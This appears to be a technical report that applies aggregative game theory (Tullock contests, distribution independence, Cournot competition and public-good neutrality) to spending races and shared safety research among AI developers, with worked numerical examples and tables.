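The table of shares also shows why the lottery contest has only one equilibrium. For a small enough total, the shares sum to more than 1. As the total grows, the sum falls without jumps until it reaches 0, so it equals 1 at exactly one total. That total determines every developer's spending.

This argument holds even if the shares don't fall in straight lines. Szidarovszky and Okuguchi proved in 1997 that a contest has exactly one equilibrium whenever each player's extra effort has constant or diminishing returns, even if all the players are different. Cornes and Hartley proved the same result more simply with share functions.

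*The Geometry of Aggregative Games* extends the argument beyond contests. It requires each player to have at most one action consistent with each possible total, and to choose each possible share at no more than one total. If a player's best replies to any given behaviour of the others also form an unbroken range, the player's share function only falls as the total rises. A game made up of such players has exactly one equilibrium. One player may depart slightly from these conditions without creating a second equilibrium, but the conditions can't be relaxed further player by player.

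Uniqueness also makes the equilibrium easy to compute when there is no formula, for example when r is below 1 or differs between developers. One guesses total spending, adds up the developers' shares at that total, and guesses higher if the sum is more than 1 and lower if it is less. Each step halves the range containing the answer, so twenty steps shrink it about a millionfold. He et al. prove that this method works quickly for any number of players whose r is at most 1.

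### When r is above 1

Suppose r is 1.5, so that a lead counts for more. The condition for the best spending level implies that a developer spends V × r × p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. Its expected payoff is therefore Vp × (1 − r(1 − p)), which is negative unless p is at least 1 − 1/r. With r = 1.5, a developer will stay in the race only if its chance of winning is at least one third. Three developers could be active only if each had exactly a one-third chance, which is impossible for A, B and C because their k's differ, so at most two of them can spend.

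If A and B are the active pair, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so their spending is in inverse proportion to their k's. A spends 1.25 times as much as B and is 1.25^1.5 = 1.40 times as likely to win. That gives chances of 58% and 42%, and then spending of rp(1 − p)/k. The other pairs work the same way:

| Active pair | Spending | Chances of winning | Total | Would the other developer stay out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
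| A and B | 45.6 and 36.5 | 58% and 42% | 82.1 | Yes |
| A and C | 42.8 and 28.5 | 65% and 35% | 71.3 | Yes |
| B and C | 36.8 and 30.7 | 57% and 43% | 67.5 | No, A would enter |

There are two equilibria in which developers spend fixed amounts. In one, B stays out even though it is stronger than C, because no amount of spending would earn B a profit given what A and C spend. Cornes and Hartley point out that with r above 1, the active players can be less efficient than the inactive ones. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, so it can't predict whether total spending will be 82.1 or 71.3. A historical accident, such as C having started before B, could decide which one occurs.

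There may also be no such equilibrium. With two developers and r = 1.5, both can break even only if the weaker one's k is less than about 1.59 times the stronger one's. If the gap is wider, the weaker developer prefers to drop out. The stronger one can then win with almost no spending, but once it cuts back, the weaker one wants to return. When r is 2, two developers have an equilibrium only if they are identical, and when everyone's r is above 2, none exists. In these cases the developers have to randomise their spending, as in the all-pay auction.

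Computation is harder because total spending no longer determines which developers are active. Each developer with r above 1 has a range of totals at which it might be active or inactive, depending on whether the total already includes its own spending. Every such developer doubles the number of combinations to check. With five developers there are at most 32 combinations, but with fifty there can be about a million billion.

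This is why He and colleagues found the problem hard when many developers have an r between 1 and 2. Finding a set of them whose shares add up to exactly 1 resembles the subset-sum problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to a given target, and their proof uses that resemblance. Developers outside this range add little difficulty, because those with r of 1 or less respond to a total in only one way, and at most one with r above 2 can be active.

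He and colleagues also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small chosen amount by changing its spending. The method's running time grows manageably with the number of players and the precision. They had Bitcoin mining in mind, where there can be hundreds of thousands of contestants. For a race between a few AI developers, running time matters less than the problem that, when r is above 1, there may be several equilibria or none.

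### What happens to the total when something changes

In the lottery contest, the formula gives the effect of a change directly. If B's k falls from 0.010 to 0.009, because its compute gets cheaper or its prize grows, the sum of the k's falls to 0.029 and the total rises from 66.7 to 69.0. Acemoglu and Jensen prove a more general result for games in which nobody can solve for the total. They call a change a positive shock if it makes extra spending more worthwhile for at least one player and less worthwhile for none. Under their conditions, a positive shock never lowers the equilibrium total, and neither does the entry of a new player. If the game has several equilibria, the result applies to the smallest and the largest total.

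This doesn't hold in every game, because each player's response to a shock leads to further responses from the others, and these can outweigh the original effect. Acemoglu and Jensen's main condition rules this out by requiring that, near any best choice, each total corresponds to a single action that changes smoothly with the total.

For contests, the condition is that each player's cost function is at least as convex as the function that turns its spending into weight in the contest. Under Tullock's rule with a constant unit cost, this holds when r is at most 1. If costs rise with the square of spending, it holds for r up to 2, so a race with r = 1.5 can still meet the condition if each extra unit of compute costs more than the last.

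The result fails in the example with r = 1.5 and constant unit costs, which doesn't satisfy the condition. With only A and B, total spending is 82.1. When C enters, the smallest equilibrium total is 71.3, so entry may reduce total spending.

Acemoglu and Jensen also work out how players respond to a shock that does not directly affect them. In a lottery contest, a developer that supplies more than half of the total spends more when the total rises, and one that supplies less than half spends less. This is because a developer supplies X − kX² when the total is X, an amount that rises until X = 1/(2k), where the developer's share is half, and then falls. When B's k falls to 0.009, A cuts its spending from 31.1 to 30.9 and C cuts its spending from 13.3 to 11.9, since neither supplies half of the total.

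Suppose that A's k is 0.004 instead of 0.008, so that A accounts for 69% of the total spending of 76.9. If C's k falls from 0.012 to 0.011, the total rises to 80. A raises its spending from 53.3 to 54.4, while B cuts its spending from 17.8 to 16.0. A subsidy to a weak developer could therefore make a dominant leader spend more and the developers in between spend less.

### Races with more than one total

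A single total is not enough to solve the race if a developer cares who its rivals are. It might, for instance, prefer losing to a company from its own country over losing to a foreign one. Dickson studies games of this kind, in which players belong to groups and each group has its own total.

He solves them in two steps. First, he holds the other groups' totals fixed and finds the equilibrium within one group, which is an ordinary aggregative game. This gives the group's total as a reply to the other groups' totals. Then he treats each group as a single player and looks for totals that are all replies to one another. This leaves one equation per group, however many players each group has.

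Only one equation remains if a player cares about its own spending, its group's total and the grand total, and about nothing else. Dickson calls such games nested. As an example, suppose four developers each have a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, and each also gains 20 if any developer from its own country wins, including itself. Its payoff is

100x/X + 20G/X − x,

where G is its country's total. Setting the gain from one more unit equal to its cost gives the developer's share:

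x/X = 1 − X/100 + 0.2 × (1 − G/X).

Adding up the shares within a country gives an equation for the country's share, G/X, for any grand total X. A country with g developers has a share of g × (1.2 − X/100)/(1 + 0.2g). The equilibrium is the X at which the countries' shares sum to 1.

With two developers in each country, X is 85. With three in one country and one in the other, X is 83.1. Each of the three spends 19.2 and the lone developer spends 25.6. When a developer has two compatriots, its country already has a good chance of winning, so it gains less by spending more for the country's sake. Without the national benefit, X would be 75 in both cases, because a developer would not care which country its rivals came from.

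The two-step method requires each player to belong to one group and add only to that group's total. It does not cover games in which every player contributes to several totals. For example, each developer might divide its money between making its models more capable and making them safer. Dickson notes that aggregative methods can handle some of these games, such as those in which people choose between producing goods and fighting over them, but these games need a different treatment.

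## Testing whether total spending depends only on a sum

Developers A, B and C spend the same total as three identical developers whose cost-prize ratios have the same sum. Economists call this *distribution independence*, meaning that the equilibrium total depends on the sum of some characteristic across players, not on how it is divided among them.

Distribution independence is useful because companies keep most of the relevant numbers secret. An outsider rarely knows what one developer pays for a unit of compute or expects to earn by winning, but may have a fair idea of the industry average. If the property holds, that average and the number of active developers are enough to calculate total spending; otherwise, total spending can differ between races even when both figures are the same.

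*When Are Nash Equilibria Independent of the Distribution of Agents' Characteristics?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985) gives examples of games with this property and a general theorem for identifying such games. The paper is four pages long, and its main idea can be proved with little more than addition.

### The theorem

Suppose each player i in an aggregative game has a characteristic tᵢ, such as its unit cost. What Cornes and Hartley call player i's *replacement function* gives the action the player would choose if the equilibrium total were X. They use this name because the player would put back exactly that amount if somebody removed it from the total. In a lottery contest, the replacement function is the share function multiplied by X.

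Suppose that there are at least three players and that all of them are active. For spending races, the theorem can be put like this: the total depends on the characteristics only through their sum if, and only if, every player's replacement function has the form

xᵢ = Aᵢ(X) + B(X) × tᵢ.

The term Aᵢ can differ between players, but B must be the same for all of them. With the total held fixed, the graph of each player's action against its characteristic is a straight line. These lines can be at different heights but must be parallel.

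It is easy to see that the condition is sufficient. In equilibrium the actions add up to X, so

X = (sum of the Aᵢ(X)) + B(X) × (sum of the tᵢ).

The only unknown is X, and the characteristics appear only as a sum. Two groups of players with the same sum and the same Aᵢ therefore have the same equation. If it has several solutions, both groups have the same possible totals, although they might not end up at the same one. The lottery contest has only one equilibrium, so there both groups spend the same total.

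To show that the condition is also necessary, suppose the total depends only on the sum, and a small amount of the characteristic moves from player 2 to player 1. The sum doesn't change, so X doesn't change. Player 3 has the same characteristic and faces the same total, so its action doesn't change. Player 1 must therefore raise its action by exactly as much as player 2 lowers its own. So at this total, player 1's action responds to its characteristic at the same rate as player 2's.

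If some of the characteristic now moves from player 2 to player 3, X and player 1's characteristic stay the same, so player 1's rate of response does too. Player 2's rate must still equal player 1's, even though player 2 has less of the characteristic. Player 2's rate therefore doesn't depend on how much of the characteristic it has, so for a given X its action is a straight-line function of the characteristic. The same argument works for every other player, and all the lines have the same slope, B(X).

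This argument needs a third player because curved responses can cancel out when there are only two. Suppose that at a total of 20, each of two players with characteristic t would supply 10 + (t − 5)³, and that their characteristics add up to 10. If both have 5, they supply 10 each. If they have 7 and 3, they supply 18 and 2, again 20 in total. Now suppose three players follow the same formula at a total of 30, and their characteristics add up to 15. Characteristics of 7, 5 and 3 lead to 18 + 10 + 2 = 30, but 7, 4 and 4 lead to 18 + 9 + 9 = 36, so 30 is no longer an equilibrium total.

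The proof also shows that if two players trade some of the characteristic and the total stays the same, no other player has a reason to change what they do. For example, an AI developer in a lottery contest would not change its budget if one rival's compute became more expensive and another's became cheaper by the same amount.

### Running the test

To find out whether a model has the property, one can go through three steps:

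1. Write down the condition for a player's best action, at which one more unit gains exactly what it costs.
2. Replace the rivals' combined spending with X − x, and solve for x while treating X as a fixed number.
3. Check whether the characteristic enters as a straight line, and whether the slope of that line is the same for every player.

The second step is unnecessary when the condition from the first step is a sum of a term in X, a term in x and a term in t, and the coefficients on x and t depend only on X and are the same for everyone. Solving for x then always gives the right form.

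When there is no formula for x, a computer can run the test by holding the total fixed and calculating a developer's best action at three evenly spaced values of the characteristic. The middle action should be the average of the outer two. In the lottery contest with X = 66.7, a developer would spend 40 if its k were 0.006, 22.2 if it were 0.010 and 4.4 if it were 0.014, and the average of 40 and 4.4 is 22.2. The slope should also be the same for every developer at a given total, so the calculation is repeated for the other developers and at a few other totals. Passing at a few points doesn't prove that the model has the property, but a single clear failure shows that it doesn't.

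The result depends on how one measures the characteristic. If developers differ in their prizes and all have the same unit cost, their responses in the lottery contest are linear in 1/V, not in V. Prizes of 125, 100 and 83.3 therefore lead to the same total spending as three prizes of 100, although they add up to 308.3 rather than 300. A model that fails the test for one characteristic may thus pass it for a function of that characteristic. Transforming the characteristic does not help if developers differ in the slope itself, or if the shape of a developer's response at a given total changes as the total changes, as in Tullock's rule with r other than 1.

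### Competing producers

Cournot's model of rival producers is a simple place to start, and it could describe AI developers after the race, once several of them have equally good models and sell much the same service. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price P(X) falls as total output X rises. Write s(X) for the amount by which one more unit of output lowers the price. A firm that sells one more unit receives the price but loses s(X) on each unit it was already selling, so its best output satisfies

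P(X) − s(X) × xᵢ = cᵢ,

where cᵢ is its unit cost. Solving for output gives

xᵢ = (P(X) − cᵢ) / s(X).

The unit cost enters linearly, with a slope of −1/s(X) that is the same for every firm because they all sell at the same price. Total output therefore depends only on the sum of the unit costs, whatever the shape of the demand curve, as long as every firm keeps producing.

Suppose the price is 100 − X, so s(X) is 1, and three firms have unit costs that add up to 60. Their outputs add up to X = 3 × (100 − X) − 60, so X is 60 and the price is 40.

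| Unit costs | Output of each firm | Price | Total production cost | Profit of each firm | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 40 | 1,200 | 400, 400, 400 | 1,200 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 900, 400, 100 | 1,400 |

Customers buy 60 units at a price of 40 whether the firms' costs are equal or unequal, and the firm with a cost of 20 is unaffected. But the same output costs 200 less to produce when costs are unequal, because the lowest-cost firm makes half of it. The firms keep the entire saving as profit.

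Shaffer and Salant (1999) show in *Unequal Treatment of Identical Agents in Cournot Equilibrium* that this is general. If the sum of the firms' marginal costs (the cost of one more unit) stays the same and their variance rises, total production costs fall, while revenue and consumer benefit don't change. A government that can influence firms' costs could therefore have a reason to make identical firms unequal, if doing so doesn't cost too much. Someone who looked only at total output and price would see no effect from such a policy, even though total profit would rise and the weakest firm would lose most of its profit.

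The neutral effect on customers depends on the firms selling the same product. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (2023) points out that when products differ, customers also care how a given output is divided among the products, because each extra unit of the same product is worth less to them than the last. If AI models have different strengths, the total alone doesn't show how well customers are served.

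### The lottery contest

In the lottery contest, developer i's replacement function is

xᵢ = X − kᵢX².

Here Aᵢ is X and B is −X². Because B is the same for everyone, the contest passes the test. Loury's race with discounting also passes, with a + X in place of X on the right-hand side. That is why unequal developers had the same total spending as identical ones in that race too.

The unequal developers can differ much more than A, B and C do without changing the total. The table compares three races in which every developer's prize is 100, so a k of 0.006 means a unit cost of 0.6.

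| Cost-prize ratios | Effective spending | Total | Chances of winning | Expected payoffs | Total outlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 22.2, 22.2, 22.2 | 66.7 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 11.1, 11.1, 11.1 | 66.7 |
| 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 | 31.1, 22.2, 13.3 | 66.7 | 47%, 33%, 20% | 21.8, 11.1, 4.0 | 63.1 |
| 0.006, 0.010, 0.014 | 40.0, 22.2, 4.4 | 66.7 | 60%, 33%, 7% | 36.0, 11.1, 0.4 | 52.4 |

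In the last row the ratios again add up to 0.030, so total spending is 2/0.030 = 66.7. The strongest developer supplies 1 − 0.006 × 66.7 = 60% of it.

Only the total and the middle developer's results are the same in all three rows. The leader spends nearly twice as much in the last race as in the first and expects more than three times the payoff. The weakest developer has almost no chance of winning the last race. Under the patent-race model, the expected wait for the discovery is the same in all three races, but the last is the most dangerous if danger grows with what the leader has built.

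The three races also cost different amounts of money. Each developer's expected payoff is V times the square of its chance of winning, and everything the developers don't keep of the prize is outlay. So when all of them have the same prize,

total outlay = V × (1 − sum of the squared chances of winning).

For the last race, the squares are 0.36, 0.111 and 0.004, which add up to 0.476, so total spending is 52.4. (Competition authorities use the sum of squared market shares to measure market concentration.) Rent dissipation therefore falls from 67% to 52% as the developers become more unequal, although they buy the same amount of compute. An analyst who inferred compute from spending would wrongly conclude that the developers were racing less.

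Because of distribution independence, a government can work out how much a cheaper supply of chips would add to total effective spending in the race between A, B and C without knowing which developer will receive it. If the supply lowers any one developer's k by 0.001, the total rises to 69.0. The choice of recipient still affects who is likely to win. If A gets the chips, its chance of winning rises from 47% to 52%, and if C gets them, A's chance falls to 45%. B's chance falls to 31% in either case.

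These results require every developer to stay active. At a total of 66.7, a developer drops out once its k reaches 0.015, so the ratios could spread only a little further than in the last row.

### Shared safety research

The theorem also covers games in which players pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose three developers each divide a fixed budget between their own use and AI safety research, which helps all of them equally, whoever pays for it. Let wᵢ be a developer's budget, gᵢ its contribution to research and G total research. Its payoff is its own use multiplied by total research, (wᵢ − gᵢ) × G, which gives the two equal weight.

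If a developer moves one unit of money from its own use to research, G rises by one, which is worth wᵢ − gᵢ to it. It loses one unit of its own use, which was worth G. It should therefore go on moving money until its own use equals G, which means that

gᵢ = wᵢ − G.

For a given total G, each developer's contribution rises one-for-one with its budget, so the model passes the test. With a combined budget of 120, summing the three contributions gives G = 120 − 3G, so G is 30.

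| Budgets | Contributions | Total research | Own use | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 900, 900, 900 |
| 45, 40, 35 | 15, 10, 5 | 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 900, 900, 900 |

The developer that gains 5 contributes 5 more, and the one that loses 5 contributes 5 less. Peter Warr established this *neutrality* result for public goods in 1983. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) find it striking that the two changes cancel exactly and that this doesn't depend on particular tastes. They find it unremarkable that people give more when they receive money and less when they lose it.

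This happens because each developer in effect divides a sum made up of its own budget and the research that the others have already paid for. With equal budgets, that sum is 40 + 20 = 60, and each developer wants total research to equal half of it. When one developer's budget rises to 45, the others contribute only 15, so its sum is still 60 and it still wants 30 of research. For the developer whose budget falls to 35, the others contribute 25, which also makes 60. No developer has a reason to choose a different outcome, so each one changes its contribution by exactly the change in its budget. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian used similar reasoning in their 1986 paper, *On the private provision of public goods*, whereas Warr had relied on calculus.

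The same reasoning applies to developers with different tastes. Suppose developer i wants G of research in total when its own budget plus the others' contributions equals φᵢ(G), which is 2G in the example. That sum is wᵢ + G − gᵢ, so gᵢ = wᵢ + G − φᵢ(G). φᵢ can differ between developers because it is part of the term Aᵢ, but the slope on the budget is always 1. The proof by Faias and colleagues uses this reasoning. They assume that everyone would want more research if they had more money, which ensures that there is only one equilibrium.

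Payoffs don't change here, unlike in the lottery contest and in Cournot's model. A developer's payoff depends on total research and on its own use, and both stay the same when budgets move, even though its contribution changes. In a lottery contest, a developer's payoff depends on its share of the total, which changes whenever its k does. Payoffs can therefore change even when the total doesn't.

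Under neutrality, a government that taxes developers to fund safety research may not increase total spending on it. Suppose the government taxes each developer 5 and spends the 15 on safety research. Each developer now has a budget of 35 and contributes 35 − 30 = 5 instead of 10. Private spending falls from 30 to 15, and the government's 15 brings the total back to 30. The same happens with any such tax of up to 10, the amount each developer would have contributed anyway.

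The total of 30 is also too low. If the three developers, each with a budget of 40, contributed 20 each, research would total 60, each would have 20 left for its own use, and each one's payoff would be 1,200 instead of 900. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) reach the same conclusion for two people. Contributors give too little because each ignores how its contribution benefits the others. In a spending race, developers spend too much because each ignores how its spending harms its rivals' chances.

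Lowering the price of research solves this, whereas moving budgets among contributors does not. Suppose a fund pays a third of every research bill, financed by a fixed levy of 4.4 on each developer. A developer now gives up two thirds of a unit of its own use for each unit of research, so it contributes until its own use is two thirds of G. The three developers' own use and the research must add up to 120, so 3 × (2/3)G + G = 120, and G rises to 40. Each developer has 26.7 left for its own use and a payoff of 1,067. Faias and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that small matching grants always leave everybody better off if everyone is a contributor. The new total still doesn't depend on how the budgets are distributed, because the slope has risen to 1.5 for every developer.

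### When a transfer changes who contributes

In the example, a developer contributes only if its budget is greater than total research, G. If the budgets are 60, 40 and 20, the third developer would have to contribute −10 for total research to stay at 30. It contributes nothing instead, and the other two contribute 26.7 and 6.7, so total research rises to 33.3. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found that a small redistribution among contributors does not change the total, but a larger one changes who contributes and therefore changes the total.

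Greater inequality can even raise the total payoff in this case. With budgets of 60, 40 and 20, the payoffs are 1,111, 1,111 and 667, a total of 2,889, compared with 2,700 when the budgets are equal. Itaya, de Meza and Myles proved in 1997 that an equal distribution of income never maximises welfare in this kind of model. The gain in the example arises for the same reason. Once a developer stops contributing, others have to make up for it, and the research they pay for benefits everyone. The poorest developer still loses about a quarter of its payoff, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives that loss.

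Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which everyone gains when people who contribute nothing give money to someone who contributes. Suppose four developers have budgets of 80, 35, 35 and 35. Only the first contributes to research, and it spends half its budget, so total research is 40. The other three each keep 35 and have a payoff of 35 × 40 = 1,400. If each of them gives 1 to the first developer, its budget becomes 83 and research rises to 41.5. Their payoffs rise to 34 × 41.5 = 1,411, and the first developer's rises from 1,600 to 1,722. None of the three would give 1 alone, since its payoff would fall to 34 × 40.5 = 1,377.

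For AI safety research, the doubtful assumption is that a unit of money buys the same benefit whoever spends it. A developer with better access to the most capable models might get twice as much useful research for its money. Its contribution would then be 2wᵢ − G, with a slope of 2 instead of 1, and moving budget to it from the others would raise the total. Some research also stays secret or is useful mainly to the developer that does it, so the others' contributions can't replace it one for one. Neutrality seems more plausible for a pooled fund that pays outside researchers and publishes what they find, because it makes little difference whose money it was.

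## Estimating the error when the condition fails

Few real races meet the condition for distribution independence exactly. An analyst who knows only the industry average can still use that average if the error is small, and the size of the error depends on how the condition fails.

Suppose three developers each pay 1 for a unit of effective spending, and an analyst knows only that the average prize they expect from winning is 100. If the analyst assumes equal prizes, the estimate of total spending in the lottery contest is 66.7. If the prizes are 80, 100 and 120, the cost-prize ratios are 0.0125, 0.0100 and 0.0083, which add up to 0.0308, so total spending is 2/0.0308 = 64.9. The estimate is about 3% too high. Total spending falls as the sum of 1/V rises, where V is a developer's prize, and that sum is higher for unequal prizes than for equal prizes with the same average.

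### A formula for small differences

The same kind of error arises in any aggregative game where a developer's response to its characteristic is curved. A developer with characteristic t would supply f(X, t) if the total were X. The n developers' characteristics have average m and variance s² (the average squared distance from m).

First hold the total fixed. A developer whose characteristic differs from the average by a small amount e supplies roughly

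f(X, m) + f_t × e + f_tt × e²/2,

where f_t is the slope of its response and f_tt is the curvature. When we add this up over all developers, the slope terms cancel because the differences from an average always sum to zero. The squared differences sum to n × s². Inequality therefore changes what the developers would supply at the old total by n × f_tt × s²/2.

The total then moves, and everybody responds. If each developer's supply changes by f_X when the total rises by one unit, a change of ΔX in the total changes their combined supply by n × f_X × ΔX. In the new equilibrium the total has changed by as much as the supply:

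ΔX = n × f_X × ΔX + n × f_tt × s²/2.

Solving for ΔX gives

ΔX = (n × f_tt × s²/2) / (1 − n × f_X).

If the response is a straight line, f_tt is zero and so is the error, as Bergstrom and Varian's theorem requires.

For prizes of 80, 100 and 120, f is X − X²/V. Its curvature in V is −2X²/V³, which is −0.0089 at a total of 66.7 and a prize of 100. The variance of the prizes is 267, so the numerator is 3 × (−0.0089) × 267/2 = −3.6. Each developer's supply changes by 1 − 2X/V = −0.33 when the total rises by one, so the denominator is 2. The formula therefore gives a fall of 1.8, to 64.9, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place.

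The denominator shows how much the developers' responses reduce the effect. At the old total, they would together spend 3.6 units less than before. But each spends a third of a unit more for every unit the total falls, which makes up half of the shortfall.

| Prizes | Exact total | Total from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 100, 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 90, 100, 110 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
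| 70, 100, 130 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| 60, 100, 140 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| 50, 100, 150 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| 40, 100, 160 | 61.5 | 50.7 |

Small differences between prizes matter little because the error grows with the square of the difference. Prizes 10 apart lower the total by 0.4, and prizes 20 apart lower it by four times as much. To use the formula, an outsider needs to know only roughly how spread out the prizes are, not which developer has which prize.

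The formula does not hold in the last two rows because the developer with the smallest prize has dropped out. Total spending even starts to rise again.

### When a developer drops out

The formula treats each developer's response as a smooth curve, but a developer can't spend less than zero, so its response has a corner where it drops out. Beyond the corner, the error is proportional to the distance rather than to its square.

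If three developers have cost-prize ratios of 0.010 − d, 0.010 and 0.010 + d, the ratios sum to 0.030 for any d. Total spending stays at 66.7 until d reaches 0.005, when the weakest developer stops spending. Beyond that point, the total depends only on the other two ratios and equals 1/(0.020 − d). It is 71.4 when d is 0.006, which is 7% above the original total, and 76.9 when d is 0.007.

An analyst who wrongly includes an inactive developer can correct the total without starting again. If the calculation covers n developers and gives one of them a negative share, −s, the correct total is the calculated total divided by 1 − s/(n − 2), provided all the others stay active. With d = 0.006, the weakest developer's calculated share is −6.7%, so the correct total is 66.7/(1 − 0.067) = 71.4.

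In the example of shared safety research, moving budgets from 40, 40 and 40 to 70, 30 and 20 raises total research from 30 to 35. It would stay at 30 only if the third developer could take 10 out of the fund. Since it can't, that 10 stays in, and the first developer offsets only half of it by giving 5 less than it otherwise would.

Only the first developer contributes after this change, and moving money between the other two no longer affects research. Budgets of 70, 25 and 25 also give total research of 35. Faias and colleagues call such a transfer partially neutral, because the total stays the same but the amount each of the two developers keeps for its own use changes by the full transfer. Partial neutrality can also fail when developers buy several kinds of goods. If the developer that gains money buys more chips and the one that loses it would have hired more staff, the prices of chips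 and staff may change, which would affect what the contributor can afford.

Dropping out causes the largest errors in an estimate when r is above 1. Suppose r is 1.4 and three developers each value the prize at 100. If their unit costs are all 1, they spend 93.3 in total. At this r, a developer needs a 29% chance of winning to break even. If the costs are instead 0.96, 1.00 and 1.04 and all three try to stay in, the weakest wins only about 26% of the time, so there is no equilibrium in which all three are active and each spends a fixed amount. There are two equilibria with two active developers, with total spending of 71.4 and 69.9, so changing two of the costs by 4% cuts total spending by about a quarter.

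*Tullock contests of weakly heterogeneous players* (Ryvkin, 2007) studies this pattern in general. As r rises, nearly equal players drop out one after another, and slight differences in strength lead to very unequal behaviour.

### Which average to hold fixed

An analyst can avoid using the wrong sum by knowing which average the total depends on. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, study two-player contests where making either player stronger always moves total effort in the same direction. They prove that each such contest has exactly one average that can replace both players' values without changing total effort. For prizes in a lottery contest, it is the harmonic mean, which is the inverse of the average of the inverses. The harmonic mean also works for three developers. For prizes of 80, 100 and 120 it is 97.3, and total spending is two thirds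 of that, or 64.9. In another of their examples, where the characteristic changes a player's odds and not its prize, the ordinary average is correct.

If costs rise with the square of spending, the correct average is different again. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 and each pays c × x² for x units. When both choose their best spending, the total is √50/(c₁c₂)^(1/4), which depends only on the product of the two cost figures. With both costs at 1, the total is 7.07. Costs of 0.8 and 1.2 have the same ordinary average but raise the total to 7.14. Efficiencies (1/c) of 0.8 and 1.2 also average 1, but they lower the total to 7.00. Greater inequality therefore raises the total by 1% if average cost is held fixed and lowers it by 1% if average efficiency is held fixed.

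Drugov and Ryvkin use this to question the discouragement effect, a common claim in contest research that the weaker player sees little chance of winning and cuts back, which lets the stronger one relax, so total effort falls. They find only one widely used model, in two equivalent forms, where both players behave this way. In others, greater inequality raises total effort, or its effect depends on which average stays fixed. The sports studies they cite are also mixed, finding that a star makes rivals perform worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting, other track and field events, and swimming.

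Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, expands total effort in powers of the differences in ability, as the formula above does. He notes that earlier work stopped at the first power, where inequality has no effect by construction. He finds that when costs rise faster than effort, a wider spread of ability around the same average raises total effort if costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough. This holds whether or not the players know each other's abilities. Bastani, Giebe and Gurtler (2022), in *Simple equilibria in general contests*, also find that more unequal players can exert more effort, contrary to standard results.

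An analyst of the AI race has to check which quantity was averaged. In a lottery contest, averaging developers' compute costs gives the right total effective spending if they have the same prize, but averaging revenue forecasts that differ between developers gives a total that is too high.

### Returns other than 1

Under Tullock's rule with r other than 1, the sum of the cost-prize ratios doesn't determine total spending. Two developers with ratios of 0.008 and 0.012 spend 25.8 in total when r = 0.5, compared with 25.0 if both ratios are 0.010.

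The size of the error is easy to find for two developers. Each one's outlay is V × r × p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, so their total effective spending is

r × p(1 − p) × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

Inequality raises the last term, because the lower-cost developer gains more purchasing power than the higher-cost one loses. It also lowers p(1 − p), because the race becomes less even. If the ratios lie a fraction d above and below their average, the last term rises by a fraction of about d² and p(1 − p) falls by a fraction of about r² × d². The total therefore changes by a fraction of roughly (1 − r²) × d². When r is 1, the two effects cancel exactly.

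| r | Total with ratios of 0.010 and 0.010 | Total with ratios of 0.008 and 0.012 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.8 | +3.1% |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 75.0 | 71.3 | −4.9% |

Here d is 0.2, so the approximation gives +3% and −5%. With three developers, the error at r = 0.5 is about the same. Developers with ratios of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 spend 34.4 in total, while three identical ones spend 33.3. The general formula doesn't apply directly to total spending, because developers respond to the sum of everyone's xʳ. One can apply the formula to that sum and then convert each developer's part of it back into spending.

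Uncertainty about r can cause a much larger error than unequal costs. Moving r from 0.5 to 1 doubles total spending, whereas a 20% spread in costs changes it by a few percent at either end of the table.

### Estimating compute from money

Outlay depends on how costs are distributed even when effective spending doesn't. In the earlier race with unit costs of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, outlay was 52.4, compared with 66.7 if the costs had been equal.

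The size of the gap follows from the formula for outlay, V × (1 − the sum of the squared chances of winning). The average chance is always 1/n, so the sum of the squares is 1/n plus n times the variance of the chances, which is X² times the variance of the k's. Outlay is therefore

V × [(n − 1)/n − n × X² × s²],

where s² is the variance of the cost-prize ratios. Unit costs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 lower outlay by 3.6, and doubling the spread to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 lowers it by 14.2, four times as much.

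This matters to anyone who estimates compute from financial reports. Dividing the outlay of 52.4 by the average unit cost of 1 gives 52.4 units of compute, which is 21% too low. The developer with the lowest unit cost buys 60% of the compute, so the average price per unit bought is 0.79. A better estimate would weight each developer's unit cost by how much compute it buys, but this requires company-level figures, which the analyst hoped not to need.

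This error disappears if developers differ only in their prizes, but the error from averaging the prizes takes its place.

### Fixed budgets

So far, this report has assumed that developers can raise any amount they want to spend. Some may instead have a fixed sum and only need to decide how to divide it, for instance between language models, robotics and drug discovery. Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky study this problem in *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026). Project i has a total return of aᵢ, and outsiders have already invested bᵢ in it. A developer that invests x receives aᵢ × x/Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is all the money in the project, including the outsiders'.

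One more unit in project i earns the developer aᵢ(Lᵢ − x)/Lᵢ². If its last unit earned more in one project than in another, it would move money, so in equilibrium the last unit earns the same rate q in every project it uses. Solving for its investment gives

x = Lᵢ − q × Lᵢ²/aᵢ.

The rate q can differ between developers, but the slope, −Lᵢ²/aᵢ, is the same for all of them, so the total money in each project depends on the rates only through their sum. Sonin and colleagues show that one equation determines this sum, and that the equation contains the developers' total budget but not their individual budgets. Moving money between developers therefore leaves the total in every project unchanged, as long as every developer invests in every project.

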